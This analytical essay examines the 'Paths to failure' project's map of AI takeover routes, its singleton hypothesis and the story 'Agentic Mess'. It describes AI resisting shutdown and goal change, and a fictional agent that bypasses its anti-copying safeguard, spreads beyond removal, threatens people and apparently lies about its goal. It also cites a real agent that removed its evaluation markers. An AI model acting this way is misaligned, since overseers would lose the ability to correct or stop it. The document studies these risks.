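# "Paths to failure" and its two stories of uncontrollable AI

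## The project and what it meant by uncontrollable AI

"Paths to failure" describes, in text and diagrams, ways people could lose control of artificial intelligence. Five volunteers posted it on 25 April 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. Two short stories followed, "Agentic Mess" on 6 June and "A Friendly Face" on 20 June. All three came from a project called "Developing specific failure stories about uncontrollable AI". A failure story here is a concrete fictional account of how people lose control of an AI.

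The project was one of fourteen at the eighth AI Safety Camp, a volunteer programme in which people from different countries form small online teams to try safety research. Karl von Wendt led the team of six, whose other members were Sofia Bharadia, Péter Drótos, Artem Korotkov, Daniel O'Connell and a participant who signed as Ishan. They started from earlier attempts to sort AI scenarios, including Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*, drew up a table of possible scenarios, and later picked two paths to write as fiction. *Paths to failure* describes its map of scenarios as preliminary and very likely incomplete.

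Von Wendt is a German novelist who completed a doctorate on AI in 1988 and founded several start-ups. In *The benefits and risks of optimism (about AI safety)*, von Wendt (2023) recalls starting his first novel at 43, while his company was struggling. He has since published close to 70 books under the pen name Karl Olsberg, some of them about AI risk. In an interview published in March 2024 in the German technology-assessment journal *TATuP*, Reinhard Heil called him an activist, but von Wendt preferred to describe himself as someone who informs the public.

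### The game of dominance

Von Wendt had worked out the project's central concept, uncontrollable AI, the year before, in an introduction to AI risk for scientists and politicians. In his account, an AI plans how to move the world from its present state to a target state, and people who dislike the target try to correct the AI's decisions or switch it off. The AI is uncontrollable if it gets around nearly all of these measures and reaches its target. He called this conflict the "game of dominance".

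A later post, *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans* (Von Wendt, 2023), widened the game to include any two or more agents with differing goals. The game has no rules, and the winner is whichever agent gets closest to its goal. A goal here is a way of ranking possible states of the world. An animal that flees by reflex has no goal in this sense, but a bird that feigns a broken wing to lure a fox from its brood probably does. "Paths to failure" kept the concept but made it stricter, so that an uncontrollable AI can overcome *all* human interventions.

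To play well, the AI has to plan, which means modeling the world, comparing the present with its target, acting, measuring the result and adjusting. Von Wendt considers the critical step to be when the AI's model of the world includes the AI itself, as part of the plan and as something it can make decisions about. He calls this strategic awareness, a term from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The term does not imply consciousness or inner experience.

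Von Wendt derives a set of instrumental goals from strategic awareness. These are goals that help with almost any final goal. Suppose an AI aims for a high score on some measure. It can't raise the score once people have switched it off, so it ranks plans that keep it running above plans that don't. It similarly favours plans in which nobody changes its goal, and plans in which it has more computing power or influence. But people want to be able to switch it off and change its goal. In the interview with Heil, von Wendt called the resulting conflict almost unavoidable.

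The derivation is sound for a system that ranks long-run futures of the whole world, but much weaker for one with a short task and no preferences about what happens afterwards. Von Wendt more or less grants this for chatbots. He wrote in 2023 that a language model on its own ranks possible outputs, and seems harmless because it does not by default try to change anything else. He worried about what happens when someone builds such a model into an agent, a system that plans and takes actions towards a goal.

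### Four assumptions and their weak points

O'Connell and colleagues state four assumptions, each in a sentence or two, before they draw any paths. The arguments for these assumptions have to come mostly from von Wendt's other writing.

"Paths to failure" begins by assuming that a sufficiently advanced AI will likely be uncontrollable. Its instrumental goals would give it a motive to resist human control, and its speed, memory, access to data and ability to copy itself would give it the means. It may not need open conflict, since, as von Wendt points out, an AI could gain control by being so useful that people voluntarily hand it decisions and resources, much as a future dictator first gains people's trust.

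In posts reported by Futurism, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected any link between intelligence and dominance. He argued that political and business leaders routinely direct staff who are smarter than they are, and that evolution gave humans drives to dominate and submit, whereas engineers will decide which drives an AI assistant has. Von Wendt answered that dominance is usually a means to an end. He wrote that he had run several companies and never wanted to dominate anyone, only to reach the targets he had promised shareholders. One reader of the post added that people have no instinct to poison ants but do it quite effectively when ants get into the house. Von Wendt also conceded that intelligence alone is not enough, and that money, connections and other people's trust matter too.

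This answers LeCun's point about instinct, but not his other point, that designers choose what an AI aims at. Von Wendt could only reply that, as far as he knew, nobody knows how to do that. The first assumption therefore depends on the third, about alignment. The word "sufficiently" also makes the first assumption impossible to refute by counterexample, because any system that people do control can be called not advanced enough, and von Wendt told Heil that nobody knows where the threshold lies.

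The team assumes that people could lose control of an AI that has neither artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability at most tasks) nor superintelligence. The AI would need only the skills to beat its human opponents, such as hacking, manipulating people and keeping them from coordinating. Von Wendt said in the interview that an AI that could not fry an egg might still get people to serve its goal. He also mentioned a cruder possibility, in which an AI spreads through technical infrastructure like a virus and nobody can remove it.

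The problem with this assumption is that people adapt. A narrow system can beat them at chess because the rules don't let them turn it off. Outside a game, people who fail with one approach can try another, such as disconnecting servers, changing the law, cutting the power or building defensive software. The team's stricter definition requires an AI to overcome *all* of these, which seems to require very broad competence. The objection is weakest against the virus case, which needs persistence more than broad ability, though people may still be able to contain a system they can't fully delete. The assumption is a persuasive reason not to use human-level ability as the warning sign, but it doesn't show that a system far short of that level could withstand a determined response.

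The third assumption is that people will probably be able to build an uncontrollable AI before they can prove that any goal they give it is beneficial. The team concludes that such an AI will be misaligned by default. Von Wendt's argument starts from economics, with the difficulty of getting an agent to do what a client wants. When someone has a house built, the client may explain the job badly, the builder may prefer to do less for the money, and defects may come to light only years later. He argues that all these problems are worse with an AI, because people understand it less and cannot sue it. The client may also forget to specify something important. He often cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a machine may push any variable missing from its goal to an extreme value, and he gives the example of carbon dioxide, whose effect on the climate nobody knew when industrialisation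 began.

In a forum discussion, von Wendt responded to the argument that a clever AI would work out what people really meant. He said that humans know pretty well what chickens, pigs and cows want, and still treat them badly. An AI could likewise know what people want without acting on it.

The weak point is the step from "not provably beneficial" to "misaligned". Nobody can prove that a given surgeon or pilot has good values either, and most of them do well enough. An AI could have acceptable goals without such proof, or stay open to correction long enough for developers to improve its goals. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two researchers who campaigned under the name AI Optimism, argued that instilling human values in an AI will be easy. A reader in the discussion of *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope and Belrose* took an intermediate position that seems about right. The reader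 thought it reasonable to hope that aligned systems can help align their smarter successors, but said that without a concrete plan this hope cannot justify putting the risk below one per cent. The third assumption is a reasonable guess about the state of knowledge, but it does not by itself settle how an actual system would behave.

### Counting bad worlds

The team's last assumption is that uncontrollability leads to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. They argue that human values survive in only a tiny fraction of the world states an AI could aim at, so there is "a significant probability" that a misaligned, uncontrollable AI would bring about a catastrophe.

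Counting possibilities gives a probability only if we also specify how likely each one is. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a LessWrong post of May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle, a straight line between two points on it, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two end points at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. All three methods treat every case as equally likely, but they give different answers because they divide up the cases differently. The claim that "most possible world states are bad" likewise doesn't give the probability of a bad outcome unless we specify how likely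 each state is.

Training also does not pick goals at random. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, make this point by parodying a related argument, that training will probably produce schemers (AIs that feign good behaviour in order to gain power later) because more kinds of goal lead to scheming than to honesty. Their parody applies the same reasoning to a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, which can be paired in 19,999 to the power of 100 million ways. Requiring correct answers to the 992 questions in the training set still leaves 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 pairings, and nearly all of them give nonsense on every other question. By the counting argument, the network should fail on new sums, but in practice it learns to add.

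Training finds good solutions even though bad ones are within reach. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately produced networks that scored almost perfectly on training data and near chance on new data. The settings of these networks were close to those of the good ones, yet ordinary training still produced a network with 98.5 per cent accuracy on new data.

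But readers of the essay found a flaw in the parody. A network that has learned the wrong rule for addition will reveal the error on the next unfamiliar sum, but an AI that understands its situation could hold almost any goal and still give the right answers throughout training, because good behaviour would serve all of those goals. If so, success in training is little evidence of which goal the AI has. Another reader recalled an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that supports both sides. An AI player trained to fetch a coin at the right-hand end of a video-game level had learned merely to run right, but moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training rounds fixed the problem.

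The count settles little, as one of its defenders' own estimates show. In the discussion under the 2026 post, this commenter put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at something like 1 in 10 to the power of 9,999. The estimate rose to about 20 per cent after allowing for what a model learns from human text, and to perhaps 50 per cent after further training. The figures were invented for illustration, but nearly all the change between them comes from beliefs about training. A good outcome does need an explanation, and the count is a reason to ask for one, but it cannot be used to determine whether training provides it.

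Russell's point about missing variables gives the fourth assumption better support, because it describes what a powerful optimiser does to things its goal leaves out. Von Wendt argues that more computing power helps with nearly any goal, and that an AI seeking it without limits could build enough server farms to overheat the planet. But the argument assumes an AI that pursues one fixed goal as far as it can, and most of the disagreement over the fourth assumption is about whether training tends to produce such an AI. Belrose and Pope deny that it does. In their view, describing an AI's goal is a way of summarising its learned habits, and the AI need not contain a separate target that it maximises.

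Von Wendt replied to Belrose and Pope in December 2023, before their essay on counting. He wrote about optimism as an attitude and left their technical arguments to others. He defined optimism as giving good outcomes more weight than their expected value, and argued that it helps when little can go wrong. Twenty publishers rejected his first book, and he lost only time. He considered optimism a bad policy for eating unknown mushrooms and a worse one for building machines that could destroy humanity's future. Belrose objected that by optimism they meant a belief, based on the evidence, that alignment is easy, and von Wendt accepted that he had not analysed their texts. His point about stakes still holds, within limits. Belrose and Pope later put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Someone who accepts that figure may still want precautions, but would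 have to weigh them against the disadvantages of delay.

### Why the team wrote fiction

Von Wendt wanted more people to see the danger because he thought shared understanding could help them avoid it. In May 2023, between the map and the first story, he argued that people often coordinate without enforcement through common knowledge, where each person knows what is dangerous and knows that the others know it too. Drivers, for example, stop at red lights mostly because they expect each other to. If the heads of the leading AI companies all understood that the race would end in an uncontrollable AI, and knew that their rivals understood it, they might stop. He saw stories as a way to spread that understanding. He was partly inspired by accounts of how two 1983 films, "War Games" and "The Day After", changed Ronald Reagan's mind about cyberattacks and nuclear war.

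The plan relies heavily on common knowledge. For it to work, von Wendt thought, there must be no one who both wants to build an uncontrollable AI and is able to. He noted that shared knowledge had failed to get everyone vaccinated against covid, so he also wanted regulation, such as tracking specialised AI chips.

A commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defended the method under "A Friendly Face". The commenter wrote that people think and persuade in stories, and that films and novels probably did more than think-tank reports to make the public take nuclear war and asteroid impacts seriously. The commenter's reply to critics who call the method just science fiction was "So what?" This defends stories as a means of persuasion, and it would apply equally well to a false story. *The danger of good stories*, another post on the same forum, warns that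 people remember a good story because it satisfies them, whether or not it is true. Each event added to a scenario also makes it more vivid and less probable. Christiano had acknowledged that his own scenarios were improbable in *What failure looks like*: "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely."

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a stronger criticism, but of the AI critics Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It says their case reads like an extended metaphor, without clear premises or a theory that data could refute. The objection about premises applies less to von Wendt's team, which published its assumptions before the fiction, but the team's work is only slightly more testable.

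"Agentic Mess" opens in the present tense with real software projects and companies, and the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong advised marking it as fiction or illustration from the beginning. Only readers who know the term "failure story" would recognise the subtitle, "A Failure Story", as such a label. In the comments on *Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)* (von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, 2023), von Wendt explained that the team had picked the scenario because few people had described it in detail and because open-source work can also end badly. They did not think it was the most likely scenario. The statement that "A Friendly Face" is not a prediction comes after the story's ending.

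### Specialised AI now, general AI later

"Paths to failure" concludes that humanity's only hope may be to leave certain technologies unbuilt until someone can give an uncontrollable AI a provably beneficial goal, and that anyone who claims to have a method must first prove it beyond reasonable doubt. On the EA Forum, Von Wendt described his position as a middle ground between going all in on AGI and stopping AI development altogether.

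He told Heil in 2024 that he thought specialised AI systems could solve almost all scientific and social problems. His favourite example was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. People could misuse it, say to develop biological weapons, but he saw no danger that it would ever acquire instrumental goals. He thought general systems, which handle nearly any task and make long-term plans, should wait until people understand them and know how to control them safely. He backed calls for a moratorium because he thought anything that slowed the "race across the minefield" between the big companies would help. He doubted that the European Union's AI Act would achieve much while nobody understood why a model like GPT-4 makes the decisions it does.

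Von Wendt acknowledged that general systems are more convenient and commercially very attractive, which would make a voluntary wait hard to sustain. Also, if an AI can escape control without being general, as the team's second assumption states, then dividing systems into specialised and general does not reliably identify the dangerous ones. He feared long-range planning combined with skill at manipulating people or machines, and a system could have both while being very bad at much else. He asked for research into the necessary and sufficient conditions for uncontrollability, so that developers would have "red lines" that nobody in their right mind would want to cross.

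## The map of routes and the claim that one AI ends up dominant

O'Connell and colleagues listed many variables that distinguish AI scenarios, then built their map on two of them. One is whether the AI acts autonomously, without people, or as part of a man-machine system. In a man-machine system, people and AIs consistently work together towards one goal, such as raising a company's shareholder value or gaining global power for a state. The people may supply the goal, the plan and the strategic awareness, while the AI supplies a few superhuman skills such as hacking or market manipulation. So even a language model that plans nothing by itself can be part of an uncontrollable system.

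The other variable is the number of powers. In a unipolar world, one AI or man-machine system is so far ahead of its rivals that it effectively rules. In a multipolar world, several coexist and have different goals. The team counts goals rather than machines, so a thousand programs are a single AI if they share one goal, or "utility function". Combining the two variables gives four quadrants.

| | Several powers | One power |
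|---|---|---|
| **AIs largely in charge** | Systemic breakdown | One misaligned AI rules |
| **People largely in charge** | Today's world | One human group rules through AI |

The team saw no immediate existential risk in the situation of 2023, when AIs had little autonomy and no organisation dominated. If one company or state used AI to gain control of the world, it could make its values permanent, perhaps in a dystopia like George Orwell's *1984*, though humanity might survive. A single misaligned AI would likely destroy humanity and possibly all life on Earth. The grid leaves out AIs that run much of the world and whose goals match people's, because the team had already assumed that alignment would come too late.

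### Three groups of routes

On some routes, people stay nominally in charge while companies and states automate more of their technical work, understand their own technology less, and come to depend on it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a pressure that could drive this. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of human work. If AI does 90 of those hours in almost no time, the project runs ten times as fast. Handing over five more hours makes it twenty times as fast. Companies therefore gain the most speed by handing over the last human steps, which may include decisions about what to research. This pressure has a limit, because a company that keeps one hour of human approval in every hundred can still work a hundred times as fast as before.

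In the team's account, dependence can end in breakdown through Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. They took this from *What failure looks like*, the 2019 essay in which Christiano argued that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals with quick, measurable results. Police forces could lower the number of reported crimes by suppressing complaints, and investors could own shares of ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have influence. People would fix such problems until the fixes became too complicated for them. A state that slowed down would fall behind the others, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer.

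Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". The second half of the essay, "going out with a bang", is about AI systems that seek influence. Such systems would do well in training because that is a good way to gain influence. They would make themselves useful until society could no longer recover if many of them failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a cascade of failures. People could also lose control quietly, with generals finding that automated forces ignore their orders.

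The map uses the whimper as its example of systemic breakdown, which doesn't quite fit, because the whimper involves no collapse and the breakdown comes in the other half of the essay. The map differs more from the essay in ending almost every route with a single AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. Christiano started by doubting this familiar picture. He thought failure would probably look different, although faster progress would bring it closer to that picture. The team also added rule by one human organisation, which arises when a man-machine-system gains a decisive competitive advantage, but they thought it even more likely that the AI would then take over such an organisation from within.

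Other routes involve autonomous AI. Developers begin with a docile system, such as an advanced language model, and give it the ability to act, as the open-source project AutoGPT tried to do in 2023 by having a model call itself repeatedly. As the system's general intelligence grows, it eventually develops strategic awareness and begins to seek power and improve itself. If several AIs have similar abilities, they are likely to fight. The fighting alone could wreck the infrastructure that supply chains need and bring down civilisation. An AI that wins, or that was far enough ahead from the start, becomes a superintelligent ruler.

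Developers have since gone a long way towards giving models the ability to act. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite figures from the AI company Anthropic on how much of its research and development (R&D) AI completed with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. These figures are not evidence about whether models that are able to act will seek power.

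The remaining routes are accidents, in which the AI doesn't have to be misaligned or out of control. An obedient AI carrying out a hacking attack might destroy far more of the internet than its operators intended, or an AI might unwittingly help someone develop a deadly pandemic. Some of these examples are closer to misuse than accident. The team set these routes aside because they have little to do with preventing uncontrollable AI, but they require fewer assumptions than the others. AI only has to make dangerous technology easier to produce before people are prepared for it. Chan and colleagues argue that this could happen in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

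### The singleton attractor hypothesis

The team expected several kinds of failure to develop in parallel until one of them caused the catastrophe. But they also thought they knew where the world would end up. A singleton is a single power that rules the world, and an attractor is a state that a system moves towards from many different starting points. The singleton attractor hypothesis says that all AI systems will eventually converge on one utility function, however many powers there are at the start and however much control people have. For a world with several competing AIs, the argument runs roughly as follows:

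1. AIs can improve their own intelligence, with or without human help, and they do so at different speeds.
2. There is no skill or knowledge that a more intelligent AI could not acquire for itself.
3. The stronger AI therefore gains nothing from cooperating with weaker ones that have other goals.
4. It removes or takes over its rivals, and its goal wins.

In the route where a human organisation is ahead from the start, its leaders rely more and more on their AI's decisions until they are figureheads. One reader of "Paths to failure" thought this required hardly any assumptions, because training a GPT-style model to predict what the human parts of the system do would probably be quite easy. A company's emails and minutes would give a model plenty to learn from, but a model that imitates managers would also pick up much of what they aim for. Imitation therefore explains how people could become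 unnecessary better than how their goals would disappear. People can also keep the legal power to overrule a system that can run without them.

### Trade and conquest

The claim that a stronger AI gains nothing from cooperation overlooks comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Suppose AI A can make 10 chips or 10 units of energy a day, and AI B can make 1 chip or 2 units of energy. A is better at both, but it gives up a whole chip for every unit of energy it makes, while B gives up only half a chip. Both therefore gain if A buys energy from B at any rate between half a chip and one chip per unit of energy.

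At a price of 0.75 chips per unit, B spends the day making 2 units of energy and sells them for 1.5 chips. It could have made only 1 chip in that time, so it gains half a chip. A also gains half a chip, because making the energy itself would have meant producing 2 fewer chips. Both gain even though B is no better than A at making either product, because A's capacity is limited and is better used for chips. The team was wrong to think that cooperation requires each side to remain better than the other at something.

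They could reply that A could instead seize what B owns. How much A would gain depends on why it is more productive. If A simply has more machines, B's machines will go on making 2 units of energy a day, and A will keep the 1.5 chips a day it used to trade for them. If both have the same machines and A runs them better, A can make 10 more chips a day with B's machines, which is 9.5 more than it gained from trade. If the war used up 300 of A's chips, A would need 200 days to recover them if it just has more machines, but only about a month if it runs them better.

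The claim that one AI ends up dominant depends on the downsides of conflict, which include the damage, the risk of losing and everyone else's reactions. These downsides probably shrink as the gap between the AIs widens. An AI that is only slightly ahead of its rivals has good reasons to trade with them, though it might well prefer conquest if it were far ahead.

### One ruler and one goal

"Paths to failure" argues that one AI would come to dominate, but its stated hypothesis is that all AIs would converge on the same goal. The strongest AI could win without the others coming to share its goal. A defeated AI could keep its own utility function but lack the means to act on it, much as a conquered people can go on wanting independence. Dominance by a misaligned AI would be bad enough for humanity, so the stronger claim about convergence adds little to the paper's case.

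In a footnote, "Paths to failure" considers one way goals could converge: rival AIs of about equal ability might merge theirs. In its example, an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that loves cats combine to produce cat-like paperclips. It considers domination more likely, partly because multipolar situations are unstable according to the singleton attractor hypothesis. That reasoning is circular, because a merger is an objection to that hypothesis. Its other, better reason is that a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy, lasts only if the players' relative strengths stay roughly the same.

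Two rivals, A and B, might both gain from a bargain, but it might not hold. Suppose A would win a war with a probability of 70 per cent, and the war would destroy a fifth of everything the two own. On average, A can expect 56 per cent of the present total from fighting, and B can expect 24 per cent. Both would do better with a peaceful split that gives A between 56 and 76 per cent. But if A is improving faster, it may be able to demand more next year, and B may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. The rivals would need to make the bargain binding, for example by jointly building a successor that pursues a mixture of their goals. That would produce a single utility function, as the hypothesis predicts, but through compromise.

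The historical evidence in "Paths to failure" is human dominance. Our ancestors' superior intelligence let them exterminate the other hominids and many other mammals, and people have since shaped the Earth with little regard for other species. This supports the worry that a more intelligent group may treat a less intelligent one badly, but not the claim about a single goal. Humans became dominant as many people with different aims who traded, fought and learned from one another, and after thousands of years they still have no common utility function. If AIs followed the human example, people might lose control to a large number of AIs that never came to share a goal.

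### Whether one developer pulls ahead

The step about different speeds has received more attention since 2023, mostly as a question about companies and states. Chan and colleagues examine whether AI that does AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress take months or less. Better AI provides a larger and faster research workforce, which builds still better AI, but new ideas also get harder to find. The returns to research effort, *r*, measure the balance between these two effects. After full automation, progress slows if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If these values held and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

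*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that accelerating growth can turn a small head start into a large one, even when rivals follow exactly the same path. If two developers' capabilities double every six months and one is three months ahead, the leader stays about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. But suppose capability is proportional to 1 divided by the number of months left before the curve becomes vertical. When the leader has 24 months left, it is 27/24, or about 1.13, times as capable as a rival three months behind. With 3 months left it is twice as capable, and with 1 month left it is four times as capable. No real curve becomes vertical, but the example shows that a head start is sufficient on a steep enough path, so the team didn't need to assume different speeds.

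*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) presents the strong version of this view, in which any gap can only widen once AI research is automated, and even a small lead becomes insurmountable. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, leading companies similarly think an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself".

There are several reasons for doubt. Chan and colleagues say the explosion could not come from software alone if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, and it is unclear whether they do. Training runs can take three months or more. Rivals may acquire the leader's technology. In a pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, forecasters gave an 18 per cent chance that the progress made from 2018 to 2024 would be compressed into two years, even if AI outperformed human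 researchers on month-long projects. In September, Chan and colleagues wrote that the productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but were probably approaching it.

A lead in AI must also turn into power over others. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might be decisive against rivals with today's systems, but not against rivals only slightly behind. Military strength may still depend mostly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and a state would need a very large lead to overcome another state's nuclear deterrent. This is a strong objection to the idea that even a small lead is enough for dominance, but it is weaker if the lead grows large before rivals can respond.

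Public rankings from late 2026 show a close race. On 27 October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its index of AI capabilities with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five companies each had a model that led at least one of the index's nine tests. The next day, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the firm ranked a Google model first with 59 points, though only selected users had access to it. Anthropic regained the lead in November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second by 17 November, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

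The order also depends on the measure. On a different index, by the research organisation Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead on software engineering alone, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Price matters too. On Artificial Analysis' index, Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 at $6.44 per task, according to the firm's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

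So no developer had pulled far ahead with its public models. This counts against the idea that the first company to take the lead keeps it, at least at this level of automation. It is weak evidence about what happens later, because the hypothesis predicts that the gap will widen once AIs improve themselves quickly. The rankings also leave out unreleased models, and Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use the relevant systems internally, where a great deal of automation could happen unseen by outsiders.

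### Coups and gradual disempowerment

A group doesn't need to lead the world to seize power in its own country. Traditional coups need many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that a small group with highly advanced AI could do without most of them. Power could also shift without a plot, if a government came to depend on a company's AI for critical strategic operations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds the danger of automated armies and bureaucracies that are loyal to whoever controls them.

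These arguments make the quadrant in which people rule through AI more plausible than the team's short description does. They also suggest that it could exist in several countries at once, which the map's division into one power or many does not capture. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that concentrated power does not by itself show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. Anyone who predicts either has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why courts, elections and other means of correction fail.

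People could lose control without any ruler. Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describe an economy in which human labour's share of income falls towards zero. People might still be wealthy from owning capital or receiving government payments, but AIs would make more and more of the economic decisions, until almost all activity served purposes that have nothing to do with people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises how the same could happen in culture, through a flood of AI-generated content, and in politics, through an efficient state run by AI without democratic participation.

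The trading example shows how this might happen peacefully. A and B have the same machines, but A runs them better. B earns 1.5 chips a day with its machines, while A could make 10 with them. A can therefore get the machines without a war by offering their owner more than B earns. If B stands for human workers and managers, each owner who accepts becomes richer, but people as a group play a smaller part in running the economy.

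Gradual disempowerment supports the team's fear of growing dependence, but it weakens the singleton attractor hypothesis. A world of many AIs with different goals might last and still be a catastrophe for people. *Why do we need social singularity?* identifies an uncertain assumption in this scenario, that technological progress will continue without interruption. A long interruption could give owners and voters time to take back control of decisions, if they still knew how to make them.

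## "Agentic Mess": an open-source agent that copies itself

"Agentic Mess" begins with AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two open-source agents from 2023. In the story, they inspire thousands of specialised agents that give financial advice, teach languages, filter news or keep people company. Many run on medium-sized language models tuned for their tasks. Developers write protocols that let agents pass work to one another, and marketplaces send each task to the cheapest bidder. The network soon does many jobs more efficiently than the big companies' models, and the companies respond by racing harder towards AGI. This puts pressure on the open-source developers, and one small group tries to keep up by building an agent that improves itself.

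### From benchmark to blackout

The agent runs on a core loop, a script that sends prompts to a language model and carries out the actions the model picks. It can rewrite this script but not the model. Its goal is to raise its average score on benchmarks, such as chess games, maths problems and image captions. One developer imagines that it might copy itself. The others think this unlikely but add a routine to stop it running more than one instance. The agent improves slowly in a closed test environment, so the group connects it to the network, where it can use other agents and better models.

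A day after the developers stop watching the agent closely, one of them finds far more benchmark results than she expected. The agent has acquired a tool for copying itself, and the copies have filled the server. She saves their code and switches the server off, but results keep arriving from copies running elsewhere.

The group warns the public and publishes fragments of the code so that others can recognise the copies. It holds back the full code in case someone releases the agent again on purpose. Companies clean their servers and block the agents' requests to language models. This works briefly, but then versions that are harder to find begin to spread. When companies shut down access to the models, some agents copy whole models to other servers. The agents now compete for computing power, and the winners are those best at getting resources for further improvement. Their fighting overloads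 online services, which destabilises finance and supply chains, and many cities suffer blackouts and empty supermarkets.

The blackouts also cost the agents computing power, so one of the most powerful agents offers to help people restore order. It succeeds, but people who try to set up networks outside its influence report threats and sabotage. The agent says its goal is now the best possible future for humanity. Its original developers suspect that it is lying and still pursuing its benchmark score. This kind of deception is central to "A Friendly Face". The story ends with a single dominant agent, as the singleton attractor hypothesis predicts. In their closing remarks, von Wendt and colleagues say they believe such a scenario would lead to human extinction.

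### The rule as a bug

The plot depends on two mechanisms, and neither requires an agent that wants to escape. The first gets the agent past the rule against copying itself. The safety routine produces an error whenever the agent tries to start a second instance, but the developers have also given the agent functions for finding and fixing whatever blocks its progress. It treats the error like any other bug and finds a workaround with the help of an outside language model. Copies are useful to it because they can share tasks and try several strategies at once.

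The developers erred by putting the safeguard inside a program that the agent was free to rewrite. A limit set by the server's operating system, outside the agent's reach, would have been harder to remove. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller example of this problem in a real agent that rewrites its own code. One version of the agent removed the markers that the researchers used to check it, although they had told it not to.

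The second mechanism is natural selection. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, 10 of which are hard to find. Each clean-up deletes 90 per cent of the ordinary copies but only 10 per cent of the elusive ones, and the survivors double before the next clean-up. After three rounds only about 66 copies are left, but 58 of them are elusive. After eight rounds there are about 1,100, nearly all elusive. No agent has to plan this. The elusive copies would eventually die out if each clean-up caught more than half of them.

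Selection only works on copies that differ, so a model can't evolve by copying its own weights, the numbers it learned in training, as Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. The agents in "Agentic Mess" largely avoid this problem because their scripts vary, but random changes to a script would rarely help. Hintze built tiny language models that reproduce by writing a program that trains their offspring. In the simplest version, about 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and none of the altered ones could reproduce, because nearly any random change breaks a program. The agents in the story choose their changes and test them, so more of their variants should survive.

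### How much intelligence the plot needs

At the height of the fighting, none of the agents is a true AGI. They are good at hacking, coordinating with other agents and manipulating people, and they are still trying to raise a benchmark score. They harm people as a side effect of competing for servers. The story shows how people could lose the ability to remove a system that is neither generally intelligent nor hostile to them.

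The ending requires a much more capable and general system, one that can guide a collapsed economy back to normal, design safer networks and persuade most of humanity to go along. The story explains the jump in ability by saying that the agent keeps improving. Its first half therefore supports the team's assumption that a limited AI could escape control, but the story doesn't show that such an AI could rule.

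### The authors' doubts and Kokotajlo's

Von Wendt and colleagues list three assumptions that they call "by no means certain". The first is that the open-source community succeeds in building agents, instead of disappointing users until the excitement fades. The second is that no leading developer builds AGI before the self-copying agent appears, since a sufficiently powerful AGI would probably stop a rival that threatened its own plans. The third, which they call an unsupported speculation, is that an agent can improve enough to copy itself by changing only its script.

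The story drew only a few comments on LessWrong. One reader praised the video version and suggested that the research group AI Impacts add the story to its collection. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised the main objection. He thought the best AGIs would always be in the big labs and that the open-source models of the time weren't smart enough to start such an ecosystem, though he still found the story "not completely implausible". Von Wendt agreed, since the team had picked the scenario for its novelty, not its likelihood.

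Kokotajlo was right that the best models would stay in the big labs, but open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, are now fairly close behind. According to Epoch AI, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones, which developers can more easily train for.

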